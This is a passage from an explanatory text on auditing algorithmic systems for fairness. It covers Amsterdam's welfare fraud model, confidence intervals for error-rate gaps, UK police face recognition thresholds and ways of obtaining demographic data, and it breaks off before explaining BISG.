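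A simulation also equalized the recorded error rates of a model that was already fair by the counterfactual measure. One group received the intervention 71% of the time and the other 40%. Before the adjustment, the counterfactual false negative rate, calculated by averaging scores instead of counting yes-or-no decisions, was 50% in both groups. The adjustment raised it to 58% in the group that had received more help and to 64% in the group that the old decisions had already neglected.

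### The Amsterdam welfare trial

Amsterdam ran into several of these difficulties when it tried to build a fair welfare tool, Smart Check. The tool gave each new welfare application a risk score based on 15 features and sent high-scoring applications to investigators. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

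The training data was unrepresentative because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

To get more reliable outcomes for testing its welfare fraud model, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that these checks had no consequences for the applicants. An unflagged application counted as a "true negative" if caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate it. Fully investigating a random sample of unflagged applications would have provided stronger evidence.

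The city compared false positives as a share of *all* applicants in each group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the results through a records request and had the city run further tests, also calculated other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | +18.5 |
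| False positives as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | +4.0 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | +18.0 |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | −6.3 |

The city's measure understated the disparity among honest applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be both honest and flagged, but among honest applicants, they were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. The figures also imply that 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants in this data set deserved an investigation. Such high shares suggest that the data did not represent ordinary applicants, in which case the false positive rates might not apply to them.

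To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that did not deserve investigation. It then tried the new model on incoming applications in 2023. The next table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

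| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; non-Western nationals, nearly twice as likely as Western ones | Men, by 14% |
| After reweighting | About equal | No correction attempted |
| Live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

Reweighting achieved the city's goal on its chosen measure, but the gap in false discovery rates and the disadvantage for full-time parents both grew. In the pilot, the nationality gap reappeared in the opposite direction. The model also flagged more people than the city intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

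The model had learned from data in which most cases deserved investigation, so its cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applications, which would explain the excess of flags. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. One possible cause, based on Kallus and Zhou's result, is that the city corrected the model with records of past investigations and then used it on all applicants. Chance may also have contributed, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications.

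The city ended the pilot in November 2023 and returned to using caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for outside consultants.

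## Estimating the gaps when group membership is known

Once an auditor has true outcomes and knows each person's group, most of the calculation is counting. The harder part is knowing how far to trust the answer, since next month's claims would give somewhat different gaps. For the claims tool, an audit runs as follows:

1. *Choose the evaluation sample.* The claims should resemble those the agency will run the tool on, and none should come from the tool's training data.
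2. *Fix the decision threshold.* The auditor takes the cut-off that the agency actually applies, or settles on one before seeing any results.
3. *Fill in the table.* For each group, the auditor counts true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.
4. *Compute the gaps*, keeping their signs.
5. *Attach an interval* to each gap.
6. *Report the counts* alongside the rates, so that readers can redo the calculation.

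For the fifth step, the auditor needs the standard error of a difference between two rates. If r is a group's rate and n is the number of people in that rate's denominator, then

SE = √[ r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B ]

A 95% interval is the estimated gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in about 95 of every 100 samples. For the false positive rates of 12.5% and 33.3%, the estimated gap is 20.8 percentage points and the standard error is √(0.125 × 0.875/800 + 0.333 × 0.667/600), or 2.25 points. The interval is 16.4 to 25.2 points.

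The formula uses the 800 and 600 correct claims rather than all 1,000 claims from each group, because only a correct claim can become a false positive. For the true positive rate gap, it uses the 200 and 400 claims with errors. That gap is zero, with an interval of −7.4 to +7.4 points. Wrongly using 1,000 for each group would make the interval about half as wide. The tool has equal true positive rates on these 2,000 claims, but the data are also compatible with a real gap of several points in either direction.

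With a tenth of the data, the tool would wrongly flag 10 of 80 correct claims in group A and 20 of 60 in group B. The gap would still be 20.8 points, but the interval would run from about 7 to 35. An auditor can use the same formula beforehand to plan the sample. To measure the true positive rate gap to within 5 points, the audit would need about 576 faulty claims from each group. Only a fifth of group A's claims contain errors, so the auditor would have to collect nearly 2,900 claims from that group. Extra claims from only the better-covered group help little, since even an unlimited number of correct claims from group A would shrink the interval for the false positive rate gap only from ±4.4 points to ±3.8.

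The formula also assumes that the auditor knows every true outcome. If the agency had investigated only a random fifth of the unflagged claims, as in the remedy for selective labels, the false positive interval would widen slightly, to ±4.8 points. The true positive interval would almost double, to about ±14.

*Bootstrapping* is an alternative that needs no formula. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the existing claims, with replacement, so some claims appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then recomputes the gap, repeats both steps a few thousand times, and takes the range covering the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For a simple gap with plenty of data, this interval is nearly the same as the formula's. Bootstrapping is more useful when the records are not independent. If some claimants filed five claims each, the auditor should resample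 claimants, keeping each person's claims together, because five claims from one person are less informative than five from different people.

### Small counts and low rates

Both methods are unreliable when a group has very few errors. Suppose a third group, C, has only 20 correct claims and the tool flags none of them. The formula gives group C's rate a standard error of zero, because r(1 − r) is zero. The gap from group A is then −12.5 points, with an interval of −14.8 to −10.2, which is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty from having only 20 claims in group C. Bootstrapping has the same problem, since every resample of 20 unflagged claims also contains no flags.

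The *Wilson interval* handles this case sensibly, running from 0% to 16% for 0 out of 20. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals of two groups into an interval for their difference, which here is about −15 to +4 percentage points. The tool may well treat group C better than group A, but 20 claims are too few to establish that. For 10 out of 80 and 20 out of 60, Newcombe's interval is almost identical to the ordinary one, so the choice of method matters mainly when a cell of the table has few or no people.

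Low rates also make ratios unstable. In the full data, the ratio of the two false positive rates is 2.67, with an interval of about 2.1 to 3.3. Suppose the tool wrongly flagged 2 of 800 claims in group A and 6 of 600 in group B. The ratio would be 4, but its interval would run from roughly 0.8 to 20, and one more false flag in group A would cut the ratio to 2.7. The difference would be 0.75 points, with an interval of −0.1 to +1.6. A difference that small can seem trivial even if an honest claimant in group B is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. An audit of rare errors should therefore report the ratio as well as the difference, with the raw counts beside it to show how few errors it is based on.

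### Why more groups produce bigger gaps

Many audits compare more than two groups and summarize the result as the largest rate minus the smallest. Because of chance, this difference will usually be positive even when the true rates are equal. Suppose six groups have 100 actual positives each, and a tool's true detection rate is 75% in every group. Each observed rate has a standard error of 4.3 points, and the largest will exceed the smallest by about 11 points on average. If the auditor splits the same 600 people into twelve groups of 50, the expected difference rises to about 20 points.

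In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested common summary measures of disparity, including the spread, the ratio of largest to smallest, and the average distance from the mean. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. Every measure was too high on average, and the excess grew as the groups became smaller. A developer who compared a tool's gaps by language and by age could therefore conclude that language was the bigger problem merely because the data contained more languages than age bands.

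Sampling error inflates the variance between groups by an amount that can be calculated exactly. On average, the variance of the observed rates equals the variance of the true rates plus the average squared standard error. Subtracting an estimate of the average squared standard error removes the bias, a correction that the statistician William Cochran introduced in 1954 for a different purpose. Suppose six groups of 100 have observed true positive rates of 68%, 71%, 74%, 76%, 79% and 82%. Their variance is 26.4 squared points and their average squared standard error is 18.5, which leaves 7.9. The estimated standard deviation between groups falls from 5.1 points to 2.8. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the convention is to report zero.

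A bootstrap interval around this estimate needs a further correction. Each bootstrap sample redraws people from data that already contain chance variation, so it has roughly two layers of noise. The "double-corrected" estimator of Lum and colleagues subtracts both by removing 2r(1 − r)/n − r(1 − r)/n² for each group instead of r(1 − r)/n, where r is now the rate in the bootstrap sample.

The test used 100 simulated groups, with either 50 people in each or between 10 and 90. The true rate was either 80% in every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance over 1,000 repetitions.

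| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the usual intervals never included the true gap, while the double-corrected intervals nearly always did, if anything slightly more often than intended.

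The correction can change the conclusion drawn from real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on a standard set of 48,842 census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000, then compared its performance across five racial groups and eight age groups. One of the age groups made up only 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, while the double-corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't show that the model is fair, because the test data contained too few people in the small groups to tell. An auditor would have to collect more data to find out.

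### Borrowing strength and testing many groups

An auditor can't always get more data, particularly for combinations such as older women from a small minority. The auditor could instead *borrow strength*, which means using data from similar groups to make a small group's estimate more stable. In the six-group example, the auditor could move each rate towards the overall 75%, and move it further when the group's own data are noisier. The group at 68% would move to about 73%, because most of the observed differences between groups could be chance.

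*Model-based metrics* (2021) develops a fuller version, in which the auditor uses the whole population to fit a statistical model of the system's scores, given the true outcome, the group and other recorded features. After checking that the model fits, the auditor uses it to calculate each group's error rates and their intervals. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) also uses regression for this purpose. A simple regression of this type would estimate the rate for older Black women by combining separate effects for age, race and sex, each of which the auditor can estimate from many more people.

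Modelling the rates requires an assumption about how groups resemble one another. If a system fails badly for one combination of attributes, a model that treats their effects as additive will spread that failure over neighbouring groups and understate it where it is worst. An auditor who uses such a model should therefore publish the raw rates too.

Testing each group separately also makes false alarms more likely. With 40 groups, no real differences and independent tests at the 5% level, an auditor would have an 87% chance of raising at least one. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to bound the disparities of all the groups at once. The auditor can then flag groups for which the model performs unacceptably and certify others for which it performs adequately, with a guarantee that covers all the groups together. The method works for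 nearly any performance measure and even for infinitely many overlapping groups. The paper tests it on benchmark data sets.

One simple way to get a joint guarantee is to widen every interval. In each bootstrap sample, the auditor records the largest deviation among all the groups, measured in standard errors, and uses the 95th percentile of those maxima as the multiplier instead of 1.96. For 40 independent groups, the multiplier would be about 3.2, making each interval about 60% wider. The wider intervals reduce false alarms but also make a real gap in a small group harder to detect.

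More recent work tries to avoid assuming by default that small groups are treated fairly. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) bases fairness measures on hypothesis tests and reports experiments in which these measures encouraged developers to gather more data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing, which replaces fixed cut-offs on estimated gaps with tests that account for sampling error in small intersecting groups.

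*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, rather than whether a gap exists at all. This is usually closer to what an agency needs to know, because with enough data even a gap of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant. The method tests all groups together while limiting the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of flagged groups that are actually within the tolerance. A tool's false discovery rate is the same idea applied to claims instead of groups. One of the simulations divides 1,000 observations among 26 groups, about 38 per group, with a tolerance of 0.25. In the version where individual values have a standard deviation of 1, a group's average has a standard error of 0.16, so a test would often miss a group only slightly over the tolerance.

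### Police face recognition in the United Kingdom

The calculations so far have used a fixed threshold. Changing the threshold changes every error rate, and the gaps between groups can grow, shrink or vanish. A test of the face recognition software in Britain's Police National Database is a clear example. Officers use the software to compare an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with photographs of people police have detained. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million photographs.

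The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which carried out the test for the Home Office, reused photographs from a 2022 evaluation of different software for London's Metropolitan Police. The set combines pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets with about 180,000 police custody images, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes two kinds of search. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the person, and the true positive rate is the share of these searches that returned that photograph. In 3,914 searches, it did not, and the false positive rate is the share of these that returned anyone with a similarity score above the threshold.

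| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
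| True positive rate, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

There is no false positive gap between Black and white women at a threshold of 0.90, but the gap is 9.8 percentage points at 0.80 and 57 at 0.70. The ratio of their false positive rates falls as the threshold is lowered, from about 99 at 0.80 to 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70. Newspapers reported the ratio at 0.80 as "almost 100 times", but its denominator is a rate of 0.1% with an equally large standard error. The 9.8-point difference is much more reliable, with an interval of about 5 to 15 points.

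Raising the threshold removes false matches but misses more true ones, and the share missed also differs by group. At a threshold of 0.90, the true positive rate was 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. At 0.80, all three rates were around 99%.

The test also illustrates several of the statistical problems above. NPL's standard errors for the overall false positive rate are about twice what the simple formula gives for 3,914 independent searches, probably because each volunteer supplied many searches. The effects of sex and race are also not additive. A model that assumed they were would predict false positive rates at the 0.80 threshold of about 6% for Black women and 4% for Black men, but the observed rates were 9.9% and 0.4%.

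NPL tested many differences at the 5% level and judged that it did not need to correct for multiple comparisons. With a strict correction for the twelve main comparisons, the false positive gaps by race and between Black women and Black men would still be significant, but the overall gap between women and men would not.

A more serious weakness is NPL's rule that a system counts as "equitable" if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. Almost any system can satisfy that rule if the test is small enough. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes an earlier NPL test of another system, with eight false positives at medium thresholds and "no statistically significant bias". With two groups of equal size, seven of the eight false positives could have fallen in one group without the difference being significant at the 5% level.

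A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the searched image. NPL therefore also counted which people the searches wrongly returned. It reweighted the searches to match the sex and ethnicity of people arrested in England and Wales, about 1% of whom were Black women and 69% white men. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 29%. The test database held equal numbers from each group and was about a hundredth the size of the real one. A larger database creates more chances for a false match, so these figures do not estimate what happens in live use.

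Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order a month later after forces complained about losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

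That share is a selection rate, which combines true and false matches. It shows that officers got fewer names, but not how many of the missing names were correct. On NPL's images, raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the true positive rate by about 7 percentage points. The loss could be much larger with blurred camera footage, which the test did not include. The police would have needed true outcomes for a sample of searches to measure it.

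Officials refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office said that at the setting in use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In NPL's results, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%.

In response, the Home Office bought a new algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Police reissued their guidance that a trained user and an investigating officer must check every match. The data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had previously told it about the bias. The software was also out of date. Biometric Update's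 *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the software's maker, Cognitec, as saying that later versions had significantly reduced bias.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, which weakens the argument that human checks make up for the software's errors. Earlier that month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had set out the government's promise of new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

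### What a reader needs to see

A gap at one threshold can arise in two ways. The system may separate actual positives from actual negatives equally well in both groups, but the common threshold falls at a different point in each group's range of scores. This is a threshold effect, and a different threshold could remove it. Alternatively, the system may separate positives from negatives less well in one group, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

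A *ROC curve* distinguishes the two. It plots a group's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Auditors should draw one curve per group on the same axes and mark the point for the threshold in use on each. If the curves coincide but the marked points differ, the gap is a threshold effect. If one curve lies below the other, the system predicts worse for the group with the lower curve.

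In NPL's figures, white women had a true positive rate of 98.6% and a false positive rate of 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. At 0.85, Black women had rates of 98.0% and 1.2%. Raising Black women's threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would remove most of the 9.8-point gap in false positive rates and lose few true matches, so most of the gap is a threshold effect. The remaining point or so suggests slightly worse prediction, although the uncertainty is large. Setting thresholds by race would mean treating people differently because of their race, but police could raise the threshold to 0.85 for everyone. On these images, that would lower the overall true positive rate from 99.0% to 97.4%.

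At its current cut-off, the claims tool is worse at telling faulty claims from correct ones in group B. Its true positive rate is the same in both groups, but its false positive rate is much higher in group B. A stricter cut-off for group B would lower both rates for that group, so the agency would wrongly flag fewer honest claimants but also catch fewer errors.

Two more plots help to explain a ROC curve. The first shows the distribution of scores in each group, separately for people with true outcomes of 1 and 0, with a line at the threshold. If many of group B's correct claims have scores just above the threshold, a small change in the threshold will change the gap a lot. The second shows the share of people with a true outcome of 1 at each score level, by group, to check calibration. If the scores are calibrated and the groups have different spreads of risk, the gap may be a case of infra-marginality.

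The accompanying table should give the four counts for each group at the threshold in use and at a few thresholds on either side, with intervals for the gaps. It should also state how many different people the records came from and how many had no known outcome. The table should include small groups even when their intervals are too wide to support a conclusion. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping them can further marginalize people who are already marginalized. An entry such as "0 of 20 flagged, interval 0% to 16%" also shows where to collect more data for the next audit.

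## Obtaining or inferring group membership

So far, we have assumed that the agency knows whether each claimant belongs to group A or group B. Most organisations don't have this information for traits such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. A benefit agency collects income, rent and household size because it needs them to calculate the payment, but it doesn't need the claimant's race. An auditor who wants to compare false positive rates by race has to collect data on race, find it in other records or estimate it.

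### Why the records leave it out

In US lending, data on group membership is often missing mainly because Regulation B, the federal credit rule, forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies. The largest exception is for mortgages, since lenders must collect this information from applicants for certain home loans (CFPB, 2017). Guidance from the FDIC, a US bank regulator, lists another exception for a "self-test", in which a lender checks its own compliance. Someone auditing car loans or credit cards will usually find no record of race in the files, but *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin et al., 2025) overstates the problem when it gives lending as a case in which the information is "completely unavailable".

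Small-business lending is due to become another exception. A revised federal rule took effect on 30 June 2026, and lenders must comply from 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. National Law Review reports that the rule keeps a "firewall" that stops the people who decide on a loan from seeing the applicant's answers. The rule also drops the earlier version's detailed race and ethnicity subcategories, so the data will not distinguish, for example, Vietnamese-owned businesses from Chinese-owned ones.

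In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list. A European agency can therefore often compare men with women using its ordinary records, but it needs a specific legal ground to compare ethnic groups. Nationality is a poor substitute for ethnicity because, in an audit like Amsterdam's, an immigrant who had become a Dutch citizen and given up any other nationality would count as Dutch.

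People may not answer even when an organisation is allowed to ask. Wang and colleagues mention people who leave their gender out of health surveys because it seems private or irrelevant, and job applicants who withhold it for fear of discrimination. Asking also costs money, since the organisation has to change its forms and protect the answers. Some managers would rather not know, because a measured gap could become evidence against them.

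Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021). Some had no access to any personal data, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. The interviewees raised problems that better software would not solve, such as who should define the categories, what counts as meaningful consent and whether a private company should infer anyone's race, and the paper does not conclude that companies should simply collect more data.

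### The proposal to end US workforce reports

Large American employers usually know their workers' race and sex, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has required them to report it since 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees, and some federal contractors with 50 or more, file a yearly form, the EEO-1, with the number of workers by sex and by race or ethnicity in each of ten job categories. Since 2005 the commission has preferred workers' own answers to the employer's visual observation.

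The EEO-1 covers employees, not applicants, and contains no decisions or outcomes, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate an error rate or even a selection rate for hiring. It still helps an audit indirectly because a company has to find out which group each worker belongs to in order to fill in the form. An auditor can then match that information to the company's promotion or dismissal decisions.

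On 21 July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The proposal, which the EEOC (2026) published two days later, would abolish six reports covering private employers, apprenticeship programs, unions, state and local governments, schools and universities. It would also end the related record-keeping duties.

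The commission's main argument is that collecting data from every large employer, without any allegation of discrimination, is probably unconstitutional. Courts require government rules that classify people by race to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The commission also argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate against workers who are not considered minorities, and that the burden outweighs any small benefit. According to the employment law firm Littler, the commission previously maintained that the reports helped it enforce civil rights law and helped employers assess their own workforces.

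The commission points out that it could still request records when it investigates a complaint. Those records will not help much if the employer never recorded its workers' race. Asking workers their race after a complaint would miss those who had left, including some of the people most likely to have been treated unfairly.

At a public hearing on 11 August, civil rights groups and researchers argued for keeping the reports (Savage and Olson, 2026, *Researchers, advocates rail against government's efforts to end workforce data collection*, Associated Press). DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, counted 16 of the 22 speakers as opposed to the proposal. Comments closed on 24 August, and the existing requirements stay in the regulations until a final rule removes them. DirectEmployers advises companies to keep collecting and analysing the data regardless, because Title VII and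 state laws may still require records.

### What Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows

The European Union has moved in the other direction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article permits some organisations to use special categories of data to find and correct bias, and it has been in force since 27 July 2026, as the privacy association IAPP confirms.

Under the AI Act, *providers* develop a system, or have it developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name, while *deployers* use one. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of *high-risk* systems, which face the strictest rules. Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. A welfare agency that bought its claims tool from a vendor can therefore now rely on the permission as a deployer.

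For the newly covered organisations, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. In every case, using the data must be "strictly necessary", and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- It could not do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
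- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ordinary data protection rules still apply. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers to keep the permission strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to robust safeguards, according to National Law Review. The final text follows that advice fairly closely.

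Some of the conditions complicate an audit. The ban on sharing seems to prevent an agency from sending the data to an outside auditor. Article 4a does not specify whether "other parties" includes a contractor working under the agency's instructions, so an agency would need legal advice before hiring one. The deletion rule may also force an agency that audits its tool every year to collect the same information again.

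Inferring ethnicity from surnames would probably not avoid these conditions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can count as sensitive if they reveal a protected trait indirectly, as when a partner's name reveals someone's sexual orientation.

The extension does not require anyone to look for bias, although the Act elsewhere requires providers of high-risk systems to do so. Article 4a also does not oblige claimants to answer questions about their ethnicity, so an agency with permission to use the data still needs a way to obtain it.

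### Asking people

The simplest way to learn people's group membership is to ask them. Self-reports record how people identify, which can differ even among those with the same ancestry. Researchers usually test other methods against self-reports. The main weakness of self-reporting is *non-response bias*, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't in ways that affect the measurement.

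Suppose the agency surveys everyone whose claim turned out to be correct. In group A, half of the claimants answer, whether or not the tool flagged them. In group B, half of the unflagged claimants answer, but only a quarter of the flagged ones do, because a needless review has left them wary of the agency.

| Correct claims | Flagged | Not flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, everyone | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |
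| Group A, those who answered | 50 | 350 | 12.5% |
| Group B, everyone | 200 | 400 | 33.3% |
| Group B, those who answered | 50 | 200 | 20% |

The survey gives a gap of 7.5 percentage points instead of 20.8 because whether claimants answered depended on the tool's decision. A low response rate alone would not have caused this bias. If a quarter of both flagged and unflagged group B claimants had answered, the false positive rate would still have come out at 33.3%, with a wider interval.

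The agency can check for this because it knows whether the tool flagged each claim, even when it does not know the claimant's group. The tool flagged 21.4% of all 1,400 correct claims, but only 15.4% of the 650 whose claimants answered the survey, so claimants with flagged claims are underrepresented among the respondents. Matching percentages would be reassuring but would not rule out bias, because opposite biases in the two groups could cancel out.

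Asking about group membership on the application form, before the tool has made any decision, removes the resentment but may not remove all of the bias. Someone with a complicated immigration history might skip the question and also have paperwork that the tool tends to flag. The agency could follow up with a random sample of the people who skipped it, perhaps through an independent interviewer, and keep the answers from caseworkers.

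American regulators have become less demanding about response rates. The 2023 version of the small-business lending rule would have treated a low response rate as a sign that the lender was discouraging applicants from answering. The revised rule no longer does so automatically, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. Lenders still need reasonable procedures for obtaining answers, but an auditor who uses the data will have to check for non-response bias.

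### Using someone else's records

Another organisation may already hold the group membership data the auditor needs. *Linkage* matches people across two sets of records, usually by name, date of birth and address or by an identity number. It can cover people who would never answer a survey, and it takes none of their time.

The match may fail more often for some people than others. Clerks may have spelled an unfamiliar name in two ways, or a claimant may have moved several times. If the claims tool treats inconsistent records as a sign of error, the people it flags will be the hardest to match, and dropping them will distort the gap much as non-response does. Old records may also use outdated categories. Until 1980, the US Social Security application offered only "white", "Negro" and "other", and those answers passed into the records of Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans.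 Many older Hispanic and Asian Americans were therefore listed under the wrong category or no useful one.

Whoever holds the linked file can see both a person's sensitive trait and the decision made about them. Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, propose that a *trusted third party* keep the sensitive data and run the bias checks for the organisation. A national statistics office is an obvious candidate, since it already holds such data and has strong duties of confidentiality.

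The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose which students to check for wrongly claiming the higher grant for living away from their parents. DUO did not record students' migration background, so Statistics Netherlands linked this information to DUO's data and supplied totals for groups of students. The nonprofit Algorithm Audit compared the groups and found that students with a non-European migration background had been selected considerably more often than others. DUO did not have to learn any individual student's background for this comparison.

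This arrangement requires a suitable body that is willing to do the work. A private company in a country without a population register may find that nobody holds the data. The third party also becomes a target for hackers and has to avoid publishing totals for groups so small that the totals identify someone.

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020 with advice from civil rights groups, measures whether guests of different races succeed equally often in booking a stay. Airbnb removes account details from the data, and an outside contractor then records the race that a host would probably perceive from a guest's first name and profile photograph. Airbnb reported that in 2021 guests perceived as white succeeded 94.1% of the time and guests perceived as Black 91.4%. The difference is only 2.7 points, but guests perceived as Black failed to book about 1.5 times as often.

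Perceived race suits this purpose because a host who discriminates reacts to a guest's name and face, whatever race the guest would report on a form. It would suit the claims tool less well because the tool never receives a photograph. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, advises auditors to distinguish clearly between perceived and actual characteristics.

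### Computing on encrypted answers

Using a third party still requires trusting it with readable data. *Secure multi-party computation* avoids this by letting several organisations calculate a total together without any of them seeing the individual answers.

A simple version splits each answer into random pieces. Suppose three honest claimants were flagged, and the auditor wants to know how many belong to group B. Each claimant's device records 1 for group B and 0 otherwise. It then makes two numbers, called shares, whose sum ends in 01 if the answer is 1 and 00 if it is 0. It sends each share to a different server.

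| Claimant | Answer | Share sent to server 1 | Share sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Third | 1 | 55 | 46 |
| Total (last two digits) | 2 | 74 | 28 |

The number 37 sent to Server 1 carries no information about the claimant's group, because the device chose it at random. Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The two totals add up to 102, which ends in 02, so two of the three claimants belong to group B. Repeating the sum for honest claimants whom the tool did not flag gives the other count needed for the false positive rate.

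*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) shows that similar techniques can also train a fair model and check it without revealing anyone's sensitive traits. Meta has used the approach for surveys. In 2022 its Instagram service began inviting some American users to state their race or ethnicity in an optional survey run by YouGov, a polling company. YouGov encrypted the answers and split them among several outside institutions, so that Meta would receive only combined results.

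The encryption fails if the server operators secretly pool their shares. Even if they don't, the totals can reveal individual answers. If only one person from group B was flagged, the count exposes that person's answer to anyone who knows whom the tool flagged. *Differential privacy* reduces this risk by adding a controlled amount of random noise to the published totals, but the noise makes small groups harder to measure. People who distrust the company may not believe a description of the encryption, so non-response remains a problem.

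### How BISG works

When none of these methods is available, American auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address into a probability of belonging to each racial or ethnic group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in its 2013 case against the car lender Ally because car lenders do not record race.

The calculation has four steps:

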